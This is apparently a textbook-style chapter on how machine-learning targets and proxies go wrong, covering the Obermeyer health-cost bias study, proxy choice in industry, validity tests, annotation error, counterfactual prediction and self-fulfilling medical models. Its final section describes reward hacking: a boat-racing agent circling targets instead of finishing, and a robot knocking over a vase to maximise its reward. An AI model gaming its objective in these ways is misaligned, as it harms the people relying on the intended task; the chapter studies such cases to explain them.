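| Discriminant | whether it picks up some other construct | a measure of social class that correlated perfectly with gender would be suspect |
| Predictive | whether it predicts related things that did not go into it | patients with equal predicted spending turn out to differ in health |
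| Hypothesis | whether it supports well-founded claims about the construct | low income goes with poor health, except among students from wealthy families |
| Consequential | what happens when people use it | teachers whose jobs depend on test scores teach to the test |

None of these checks gives a simple pass or fail, and some can mislead. COMPAS, a tool for estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests. This would look like convergent validity, but all of the tools would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count false arrests.

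Content validity also requires the designer to decide what the construct is. "Need for care" could mean having many illnesses, being close to an emergency, or standing to gain a lot from more attention. Jacobs and Wallach want designers to state which meaning they are measuring, but don't insist that only one is correct.

### A risk score that predicted spending

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial product that worked much like the hospital's model above. US health systems used it to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored roughly 200 million people a year. The researchers had data on the product that outsiders can rarely study: the model's inputs, its scores, the variable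 it predicted, and records of what later happened to the patients.

The insured patients came from one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict total medical spending in the next year. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

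The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score:

| At the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Spending in the predicted year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending in the predicted year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Black and White patients with the same score had nearly equal spending, as they should if the model predicts spending well, but Black patients were in worse health. Their laboratory tests and vital signs showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Using earlier studies, the researchers estimated that the gap in blood sugar alone corresponded to a 30% difference in mortality.

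The tests and vital signs help because a count of diagnoses also depends on access to care. A patient who seldom sees a doctor has fewer chances to be diagnosed, and the Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits on average (4.3 a year compared with 4.9). If some of their illnesses went unrecorded, the true gap in health was larger than the gap in diagnoses.

Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They generated less spending on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research that suggests possible reasons. Even insured people can find it hard to get to a clinic or take time off work, many Black patients have less trust in the health system, and some doctors perceive Black patients differently. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more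 preventive care when their doctor was Black. The study did not measure how much each factor contributed. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted spending accurately would underestimate Black patients' needs, even with race left out of its inputs.

The researchers ran a simulation to gauge the effect on who gets help. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on illnesses recorded in the year that the score was meant to predict, so no real model could have made them in advance. The increase measures how far the ranking departed from one based on health, and a retrained model should be expected to produce a smaller one.

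### Other targets for the same patients

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. The models had the same kinds of input and the same training procedure, and differed only in the target. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in its top 3%, among patients held out of training:

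| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the others. The racial make-up of the top group varied much more than the models' performance did, and the Black share nearly doubled between the first model and the last, to 26.7%. That figure is a more realistic guide than 46.5% to what changing the target can achieve.

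Predicting cost seemed reasonable because saving money was one of the programme's aims, and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management works mainly by preventing emergencies and can increase other spending, such as on primary care. Avoidable cost therefore fits the aim of saving money more closely than total cost does. All three targets also assume that the patients at greatest risk benefit most from help.

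Doctors made the final decision to enrol each patient, but their decisions did little to correct the effects of the choice of target. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each score level, at the same rates, the figure would have been 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. If it had picked the patients with the highest predicted number of illnesses within each level, the figure would have been 26.9%.

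The researchers then contacted the algorithm's developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested changing only the model's target, from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

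When the paper came out, its authors were working unpaid with the developer to build better health measures into a future version. The 84% figure comes from rankings of patients in stored data. It is good evidence that changing the target can remove most of this kind of bias, but it does not measure how patients fared under a new product.

### Why testing against the proxy hides the fault

A developer who tested the original model in the usual way would have found little wrong with it, because it predicted spending well, and about equally well for Black and White patients. As with the library's waived fines, the test labels had the same faults as the training labels. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, point out that performance measures therefore miss the resulting bias. A test shows a higher error rate for one group if the target is merely harder to predict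 for that group, but the error rate can look fine if the recorded target misrepresents the group.

The measured error for the two patients at the start is zero, so comparing errors across groups would not reveal the problem either.

Testing against the proxy can also lead a developer to choose the worse model. In the comparison of targets, the patients selected by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, and those selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1%. A developer who judged the two by how well they find expensive patients, as the industry did, would have chosen the cost model, which selected the fewest Black patients.

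The same thing can happen wherever the label records what an institution did. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes an admissions algorithm at St George's Medical School that learned from past admissions decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. Such a model looks accurate when tested against those decisions because it copies them. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims, but its label was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which covers honest mistakes as well as fraud.

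To expose this kind of fault, researchers need a second measure of the construct, obtained another way. Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills. The second measure can be imperfect, but its faults must differ from those of the first. Comparing two arrest-based scores, for example, would reveal nothing about unrecorded crime.

### How a team settles on a proxy

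Passi and Barocas studied how such targets come about in practice. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017, and conducted more than 50 interviews with its staff. Their paper describes one project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp (all names are pseudonyms). CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold those details to car dealers as leads. A manager wanted to use data science to improve the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

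"Quality" is a construct, and over the course of the project the team replaced it several times:

| Target | Why the team adopted it | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A good lead | it was what the manager asked for | staff disagreed about what it meant |
| A lead that a particular dealer would finance | dealers want leads that bring in business | few dealers told CarCorp which loans they approved |
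| The person's credit score | it strongly affects dealers' decisions | CarCorp had it for only about 10% of leads, as ranges that overlapped |
| Whether the score is above 500 | market research suggested that 500 was the level that mattered | many people were in a range of 476 to 525 |

Each step had a sensible justification. CarCorp couldn't look up exact scores because US law required each person's consent. Splitting the scores at 500 spared the data scientist from reconciling most of the overlapping ranges. But the best models for the final target did only slightly better than a coin flip, and adding free tax data on the people's neighbourhoods did not help. The team considered buying better data from a credit bureau, but could not tell whether it would help without buying it. The company halted the project two months later.

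By the end, the proxy had also changed how people thought about the goal. When a business analyst explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to distinguish different kinds of low credit score and did not mention the original difficulty of deciding what makes a good lead.

The two targets would have affected borrowers differently. Matching people with the dealers most likely to finance them would give nearly everyone some chance of a loan, but it would repeat any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. Classifying people by credit score might lead dealers to consider borrowers they had previously overlooked, but it would shut out everyone below 500, even if some dealers had been willing to lend to them. Passi and Barocas do not consider either target clearly fairer. They observed that the team never explicitly discussed the question, and that the available data, the cost of more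 data and the needs of the business shaped the target much more than anyone's ethical views did.

This is a detailed account of one project, which never produced a working product. The researchers report seeing similar dynamics in other projects at the same company, but this kind of fieldwork cannot establish how common they are. The account does help explain the cost target in the health study. Insurance claims contain a precise figure for cost but none for need, so a team under pressure to deliver a model will tend to use cost.

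### Do people drift towards targets that are easy to predict?

Trying a new target at CarCorp took weeks of work, but automated tools can now train and test a model for a new target almost immediately. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment on how people choose targets with such a tool.

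The researchers recruited 48 students who had taken a course or tutorial in machine learning. The students worked with survey data on how COVID-19 had affected university students, and chose a target for a model meant to predict whether someone's mental health or academic performance had suffered. The data included ten relevant yes-or-no answers, such as whether a student felt worried about mental health. A target could be any one of them, or any two joined by "or", which gave 55 candidates. The researchers picked the answers so that the targets closest to the goal were not the easiest to predict.

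For any target, the tool trained a model and displayed its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it found. It came in four versions, and each student used two of them:

- The baseline version made no recommendations.
- The performance version listed the targets with the highest sensitivity first.
- The relevance version listed the targets closest in meaning to the goal first, and displayed a relevance score.
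- The combined version displayed both scores, and put first the targets that no other candidate beat on both.

With the baseline and performance versions, students chose targets that were easier to predict but less relevant to the goal. Average relevance with each of these versions was more than one standard deviation lower than with either of the other two. Students using the baseline version tended to start with relevant targets and then drift towards ones with higher sensitivity. Students do not seem to have noticed the loss of relevance, because they rated their final choice "moderately relevant" on average with every version. Guo and colleagues call this tendency performance bias. They suggest that a number on the screen is easier to pursue than a judgement about meaning, and that also displaying a number for relevance restores some balance.

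A language model produced the relevance score by comparing the wording of the target with that of the goal. The researchers also used this score to grade the students' choices, which gave an advantage to the versions that displayed it. They therefore built a second relevance measure from the students' own comparisons of pairs of targets, and found the same pattern.

Other limits are harder to remove. The participants were students, and a hospital manager or social worker might stay more focused on the goal. Sensitivity is also easy to inflate, since a model that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%. Guo and colleagues argue that fast iteration amplifies performance bias, but all four versions gave instant results, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of speed from the effect of seeing a performance score.

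A relevance score like this one also probably would not have flagged the health-cost target, because "cost of care" and "need for care" are close in meaning. Cost was a poor measure because some patients get less care for the same illness, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that comparing texts can miss causal relationships of this sort.

### Testing a score against something it should not predict

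Coston proposes a statistical check that a developer can run before deploying a model, even if nobody can observe the true construct. The developer names one or more permissible proxies, which are acceptable stand-ins for the construct, and an impermissible one, which the model should not predict. A law school might accept grades and passing the bar exam as signs of success, and name race or gender as impermissible. The developer then tests whether the model's score predicts the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one. If it doesn't, the school has no good evidence that the score measures success.

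The test has three steps when there is one permissible proxy:

1. Fit a separate curve for each outcome that converts the model's score into a probability of that outcome, using data set aside for the purpose.
2. For each person, compute the loss for both outcomes and take the difference, Δ = loss on the impermissible outcome − loss on the permissible outcome.
3. Test whether Δ tends to be above zero.

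With several permissible proxies, the developer ranks the losses for each person and tests whether the impermissible outcome tends to rank among the worst predicted. In both versions, the developer starts by assuming that the model fails. A clear result in the model's favour is evidence that it predicts the right kind of thing, at least compared with the named alternative. Any other result is inconclusive, since the sample may have been too small.

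The test is whether the score predicts success in law school better than it predicts race. A correlation between the score and race is not enough to fail the test, because race and success may be related as a result of past inequality, and a valid measure of success would then predict race to some extent.

Coston applied the test to records of US law students. The model used undergraduate grades and law school admission test scores to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. It passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, because whether a student was white was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A second model, trained with a method meant to remove information about race from its workings, also failed.

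The race result needs careful interpretation because 93% of the students were white. If the score were pure noise, the first step would assign every student a 93% probability of being white and a 50% probability of above-median grades. The average log loss would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades. A score with no information would therefore seem to predict race better than grades, because guessing "white" is usually right. Coston presents the first step as a way to keep differences in base rates from distorting the comparison, but it does not remove this advantage.

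The same study contains better evidence against the original model. The AUC of the model's score, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades, so the score separated students by race much better than by later performance. The result for the specially trained model is harder to interpret, because its scores correlated only weakly with race and the base rate may explain much of its failure. Comparing each loss with the loss from always guessing the base rate would make the test more informative.

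The second application tested COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy. The test did not establish that the scores predict re-arrest better than they predict whether a defendant is under 25. Defendants under 25 are a minority, so the base rate may have affected this result too. With race as the impermissible proxy, the scores narrowly missed passing, with a p-value of 0.0255 when the maximum was 0.025 after a correction for running two tests. Coston stresses that passing would not have validated re-arrest as a measure of crime, because the test takes the permissible proxy as given.

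That limit matters for the health-cost model, which Coston cites as an example of a bad proxy. Its scores barely distinguished Black from White patients, who were on average at the 52nd and 50th percentiles, so a test with race as the impermissible outcome would have detected little. The model's fault was that Black and White patients with the same score had different levels of illness. A developer would need to compare the groups' health at equal scores to discover this, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Coston's test is better suited to a model like the law school's, which mostly tracks something other than its stated purpose.

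### When people supply the labels

Many labels come from annotators, people paid to sort texts or images into categories. Developers often call these labels "ground truth" and treat disagreement between annotators as random noise. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, instead treat each label as a measurement and model where its errors come from.

In their basic model, three things affect whether an annotator gives the correct label. Some items are harder than others, some annotators are consistently less accurate or stricter, and anyone can make a mistake when tired or distracted. Improving the instructions may help with difficult items, while asking the same person again may catch a lapse of attention. The extended model adds a fourth component because two careful people may have different but stable views of the right label, for example when judging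 whether a remark is offensive.

Chew and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and explain their answers. Two months later, the same four people judged all of the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. The researchers could therefore define an error in two ways, as a label that departs from the consensus or as a label that its own author later rejects. The choice changed where the errors seemed to come from:

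| Source of variation | Error means departing from the consensus | Error means rejecting one's own label |
|---|---|---|
| The item | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| The annotator | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| The occasion | 0.22 | not estimated |

(The numbers are standard deviations on the scale of log-odds, so a larger number means that the source has more influence on the chance of an error.)

Errors come mainly from difficult sentences under the first definition, and almost entirely from differences between people under the second. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a label that departed from the consensus, but lower odds of a label that the annotator who gave it rejected. Annotators apparently stood by their own readings of ambiguous sentences even when the others disagreed. The factor of nine is partly a product of the method, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations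 themselves.

In a third analysis, Chew and colleagues modelled whether one annotator would accept another's label. Annotators accepted about 90% of the labels overall. Some were stricter than others, and some pairs agreed more than expected from their general strictness. The researchers conclude that individual truths fit this task better than a single correct answer, and that developers should preserve the range of labels for such tasks instead of reducing it to a majority vote.

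The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Four people are too few to estimate reliably how much annotators vary in general, and in the third analysis, differences between items mattered nearly as much as differences between judges. The pairs also included people judging their own labels, which may explain some of the extra agreement. The researchers point out that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training. Stronger tests would need more annotators and repeated judgements on several kinds of task.

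Neither definition of error would reveal a mistake that all the annotators share. For example, library clerks who all wrongly waive fines for regulars would agree with one another, and each would probably make the same decision two months later.

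## Is an accurate prediction what the designer wanted?

Suppose a hospital has solved the problems described so far. Its records cover the right patients and measure the right outcome, death within a year, without error. The hospital has one place left on a programme of intensive follow-up care, and two patients could take it.

| | Risk of death without the programme | Risk with the programme | Reduction |
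|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Patient B | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

A perfect model of the risk without treatment outputs 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, so a hospital that helps whoever is at highest risk gives the place to A. If the hospital made this choice for 100 such pairs, it would prevent about 2 deaths. Choosing B each time would prevent about 30. The model's predictions are correct, but the hospital needed to know how much treatment would reduce each patient's risk.

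Let Y(0) denote a patient's outcome without the programme and Y(1) the outcome with it. The risk model estimates the average of Y(0) among patients with the same features x. The hospital needs the average difference between Y(0) and Y(1) among those patients, known as the conditional average treatment effect. Each patient either gets the programme or does not, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. The records therefore have no column for the effect, and the hospital cannot train a model on it as it does on deaths.

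Many institutions do not predict Y(0). In their 2025 paper on joining prediction to intervention, Liu and colleagues report that it is more common to train on all past records without modelling what help the people in them received. Suppose doctors used to give the programme to two-thirds of patients like B. The recorded death rate for such patients would be ⅓ × 40% + ⅔ × 10% = 20%. If the programme then closed, their risk would double to 40%, but the model would still predict 20%.

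### Labels record what people did

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this problem target specification bias. It arises when the labels represent the target differently from how decision-makers define it. Doctors usually want to know what would happen to a patient under a given action, while labels record what happened under past actions.

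Tal's main example dates from 1995, when Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, worked on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. His neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. Another program learned readable rules from the same records, and one of them was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was probably because doctors gave patients with asthma more care, often admitting them directly to intensive care, which reduced their death rate. A hospital that relied on such predictions would have given these patients lower priority for the care that was protecting them.

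Better labels would not have helped, because nothing suggests that anyone miscounted the deaths. Even perfect records would describe patients with asthma who got special treatment, and the doctors needed to know what would happen if everyone got the same treatment. More records from the same hospital would repeat the pattern. To observe the results of equal treatment directly, the hospital would have to withhold intensive care from people with asthma. In the health-cost study, by contrast, the developer could replace spending with a better variable from the same records.

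Tal compares the problem with timekeeping. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom that nothing disturbs, and no laboratory has one. Physicists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal. For example, they vary the density of the atoms and work out what the frequency would be at zero density. They include the uncertainty of that estimate in the clock's total uncertainty. Similarly, Tal wants developers of medical models to state which conditions the target holds equal, investigate how actual care differed from them, and report accuracy against that target with a margin for what they don't know. Readable models and statistical methods for estimating causes can help, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide which comparison matters.

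To choose between patients A and B, the hospital needs a prediction for each action it could take, because holding care equal does not settle the choice. If "equal care" means that no one gets the programme, the corrected model still ranks A first. Tal accepts that doctors may want several predictions.

### Good predictions, wrong hidden quantity

Steinhardt argues more generally, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, that a model can predict everything anyone observes and still be wrong about a hidden quantity, such as the effect of a policy or the preferences behind a person's choices.

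He says when to expect this. A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true distribution of outcomes. Otherwise it is misspecified, which is separate from whether the objective is misspecified. If the model is well-specified, then with enough data and under some technical conditions, the setting that predicts best is the true one. A misspecified model has no true setting, and the setting that predicts best depends on where the data came from.

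Fitting a straight line to a curve is a simple example. If the true relationship is y = x² and the data are spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, the best line has a slope of 1. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 3, the best line has a slope of 5. More data from the same range would not change either slope, so the difference is not due to overfitting.

Steinhardt's example of a hidden quantity is how much a shopper values a drink. Economists infer such values from purchases, using a model in which recorded facts such as price affect the value and the value affects the purchase. People want cold drinks on warm days, but the data may not include the temperature. The model may attribute the effect of the weather to some recorded variable that tends to accompany it. If a shop discounts lemonade every July, the model could attribute the extra sales to the discount and predict them correctly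 each summer, but it would badly overestimate the effect of a discount in January.

Steinhardt proposes judging an inferred quantity by whether it leads to good predictions in many situations, including the one the planned intervention would create. He concedes that it is less clear how to train a model for this, because the data usually don't include those situations.

Readers of the post raised several objections. One doubted that thinking about hypothetical situations avoids misspecification, since predictions about them also need a correct model. Another thought the problem was too little data or too little variety in it. A third argued that a sufficiently capable system fitting a line to a parabola would try other formulas until one fitted.

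Patient B's case suggests that the objection about data is partly right. Suppose doctors have always given the programme to every patient like B, and 10% of them die. The programme may have cut their risk from 40%, or it may have done nothing for people whose risk was already 10%. The records would be identical either way, so even a perfect formula for recorded deaths leaves the effect unknown. A more capable system could replace the line with a parabola, but it would still need further information to find the effect. Steinhardt's guarantee for well-specified models must therefore assume that different values of the hidden quantity would produce different data.

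### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A lender that retrains on accepted applicants can go wrong because it never sees whether the rejected ones would have repaid. An accurate model can do harm even when the institution observes every outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical cancer clinic.

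The clinic gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the clinic decides to reserve it for those with the longest expected survival. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and correctly predicts worse survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic withdraws it from the patients who were benefiting and continues to treat the others, who don't benefit.

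To put numbers on this, suppose half the patients have each kind of tumour:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes one patient in ten to die. The model's AUC rises because the patients the model ranked lower now do even worse, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

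Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC signals harm. They assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, that the clinic previously treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment then changes, so the direction of the change in AUC reveals whether that group did better or worse:

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
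|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | harm | benefit |
| No one treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | benefit | harm |
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a poor outlook treated | benefit | harm |
| No one treated | Only patients with a poor outlook treated | harm | benefit |

The last row includes a case that people often hope for in medical prediction, where doctors start treating high-risk patients and save some of them. The AUC then falls, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was helping doctors save lives.

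Another standard check is whether a model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after the clinic adopts it only if treatment decisions don't change, or change only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. A calibrated model that changes outcomes therefore loses its calibration, whether the outcomes get better or worse. In the example above, the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive. A retrained model would predict 20%, which would seem to justify withholding treatment.

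These theorems and simulations don't measure how often this happens in real clinics. In the simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. Real models use many features, and doctors rarely treat everyone alike, so the table is only a rough guide. The researchers recommend the table for checking past deployments, but prefer a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares how their patients fare. They note that guidance from US and European drug regulators on monitoring such software focuses on predictive performance.

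*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a mistaken rule of this kind could persist. Suppose a hospital reserves a scarce machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body for patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model puts people who have had stem-cell transplants below 10%, they never get the machine, and the hospital won't find out when better technology makes it worth using on them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that acting on the prediction impairs learning even if the patients would have died anyway, because it changes how they die and hides whether their deaths were avoidable.

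*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a prediction of a poor outcome. That would help, but doctors probably choose those patients for reasons missing from the data, so the problem of selective labels would remain.

### The case against deciding by prediction

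Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a whole category of systems, those that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. From 387 articles, reports and web pages, they collected 47 potential examples and chose eight consequential ones to study, including tools for pre-trial detention, child welfare, hiring and lending. They tested each against seven objections:

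- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The recorded target differs from what the institution cares about.
- The training data come from a different population.
- Many events in people's lives are hard to predict at all.
- Errors fall unequally on different groups, and technical fixes don't remove the causes.
- People cannot effectively contest the decisions.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

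The researchers found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. The first objection is the problem of patients A and B. A college's model might correctly predict that a student will leave, but extra tutoring will not keep her if she is moving to another city. The decision can also alter the outcome, as when higher bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend. To show the limits of prediction, they cite a finding that a simple model with two inputs nearly matched the reoffending tool COMPAS, which could use 137.

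They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers show otherwise, and that critics should not have to prove harm in each case. Their alternatives include simple published categories, lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and increasing the supply of the scarce resource. They demand less justification when the stakes are low, as with travel advertisements.

The survey shows that the problems are widespread among prominent systems, but it is weaker evidence of their severity, since some entries rest on related applications or on the researchers' own reasoning. An agency that gives up prediction must still make decisions, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that rules and human judgement also have serious flaws. The record of systems in use is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation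 rates at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points. The trial tested advice and data together, so the gain cannot be attributed to the predictions alone. Liu and colleagues also cite an observational study that found weak or no effects from Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout.

### When risk is a good guide to benefit

Defenders of prediction can reply that patients A and B are an unusual pair. If a drug cut everyone's risk by a quarter, it would lower A's risk from 80% to 60% and B's from 40% to 30%, so ranking patients by risk would also rank them by benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give cholesterol-lowering drugs as an example where doctors expect high-risk patients to benefit more. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, write that relying on accurate prediction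 is usually justified on the grounds that the treatment effect rises or falls steadily with risk and that there is no limit on how many people can get the treatment.

In some decisions, the designer already knows what the action does. A 2015 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues gives the example of carrying an umbrella. The umbrella doesn't affect the rain, and everyone knows it keeps people dry, so the decision needs only a forecast. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real policy problem of this kind. Liu and colleagues offer a possible one, a programme in Los Angeles that predicts who will become homeless and offers them cash. Prediction would be enough there if the cash worked so well for nearly everyone that differences in its effect hardly mattered.

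Risk is also much easier to estimate than effects. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) notes that choosing by risk can compete with choosing by estimated effect when the two are strongly correlated, or when samples are too small to estimate effects well. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that choosing by risk tends to beat choosing at random. In its simulations with more accurate effect estimates, choosing by effect did better than choosing by risk, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people however little they gained.

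A randomised trial can test whether benefit rises with risk:

1. Give the treatment to some people at random.
2. Train a model of the untreated outcome, using only people who did not get the treatment.
3. Sort other participants, treated and untreated, into bands by their predicted risk.
4. Compare the treated and untreated people within each band, and see whether the difference grows from band to band.

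Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, investigated this question with a trial of more than 53,000 community college students in New York. The treatment was a series of texts and emails reminding students to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. Among policies for reminding only some students, choosing those with middling chances of applying worked best, and even choosing those most likely to apply worked well. Choosing those least likely to apply did very poorly, although they seem to need reminders most. The researchers estimate that reminding the best half of the students achieves about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

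A simple model explains much of the pattern. Suppose a reminder doubles each student's odds of applying. A 10% chance becomes 18%, a 50% chance becomes 67%, and a 90% chance becomes 95%, so the gain is largest in the middle. Athey and colleagues applied a model of this form to each student's predicted chance of applying without a reminder. It was much better at choosing which students to remind than a flexible method that estimated effects directly, because the flexible method's estimates were noisy. The risk prediction was useful as an input to a model of effects, even though ranking students by risk alone was a mistake.

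Liu and colleagues describe two other cases where the assumption looks doubtful. A US programme predicted how long people would claim unemployment benefits and required those with long predicted claims to attend employment services. Predicted duration was largely unrelated to how much the services helped. In Cook County, Illinois, a guideline recommended supervision before trial for defendants with high risk scores. Supervision seemed to reduce missed court dates slightly more for riskier defendants, but its estimated effect was larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others at similar risk. The Cook County estimates depend on the assumption that supervision was as good as random among defendants with the same recorded features, because they do not come from a randomised trial.

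The Cook County data also show a limit of comparing risk bands, which is that average benefit can rise with risk even when people at the same risk benefit very differently. In the simulations in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (2026), too, participants with the same baseline risk can have different predicted effects depending on their other characteristics.

Liu and colleagues recommend that designers work out how a prediction will change decisions, and how those decisions will change outcomes, before choosing what to predict. They accept that a society may have moral reasons to help the worst-off first, rather than the people who would benefit most. To prefer patient A on those grounds, the hospital would have to value each point of A's risk reduction at least 15 times as much as each point of B's. People may also disregard estimates of effects. In one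 large pilot study, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

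## What goes wrong when the loss function leaves something out?

A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward is the number of boxes that arrive. Somebody then leaves a vase of water on its usual route. The robot knocks the vase over, because going around would take longer and the reward doesn't depend on the vase. Dario Amodei and colleagues posed this problem in 2016, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses it to compare reward functions with contracts. The vase is an omitted consideration. Training in rooms full of vases would not help, since the reward would be the same whether they stood or fell, and neither would a more accurate count of boxes.

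### Why designers leave things out

Economists and lawyers have long recognised that almost nobody can write a complete contract, one that specifies what each party must do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but it leaves out exceptions that the parties intend. The seller need not deliver if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, and the buyer need not pay for rotten peas. Most of the reasons contracts have gaps also apply to rewards.

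A loss function may leave something out because the designer never thought of it. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and did not foresee that it could score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Such surprises may become more common as systems do more kinds of work. A software agent with 10 tools has 45 pairs of tools that might interact badly, and one with 100 tools has 4,950. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume that a fixed share of these pairs each add a separate aspect of quality. If so, tests will cover a shrinking share of what matters unless the amount of testing grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. But counting pairs does not measure how much each one matters, and many may matter very little.

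Designers may also know about a consideration but have no practical way to measure it. Contracts tend to omit what a court could not verify, for much the same reason. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to write a reward for making room for other drivers so that traffic keeps flowing. Sometimes designers leave something out on purpose and plan to add it once they have seen the system in use, as parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate. This is sensible only if the system cannot do much harm in the meantime.

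Other considerations depend on context. The robot's reward could include a penalty for breaking vases, but if the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, the vase doesn't matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then suppose that the vase is sacred, and that the patients believe breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. A fixed penalty does not account for these differences, and neither does a general rule to disturb the surroundings as little as possible.

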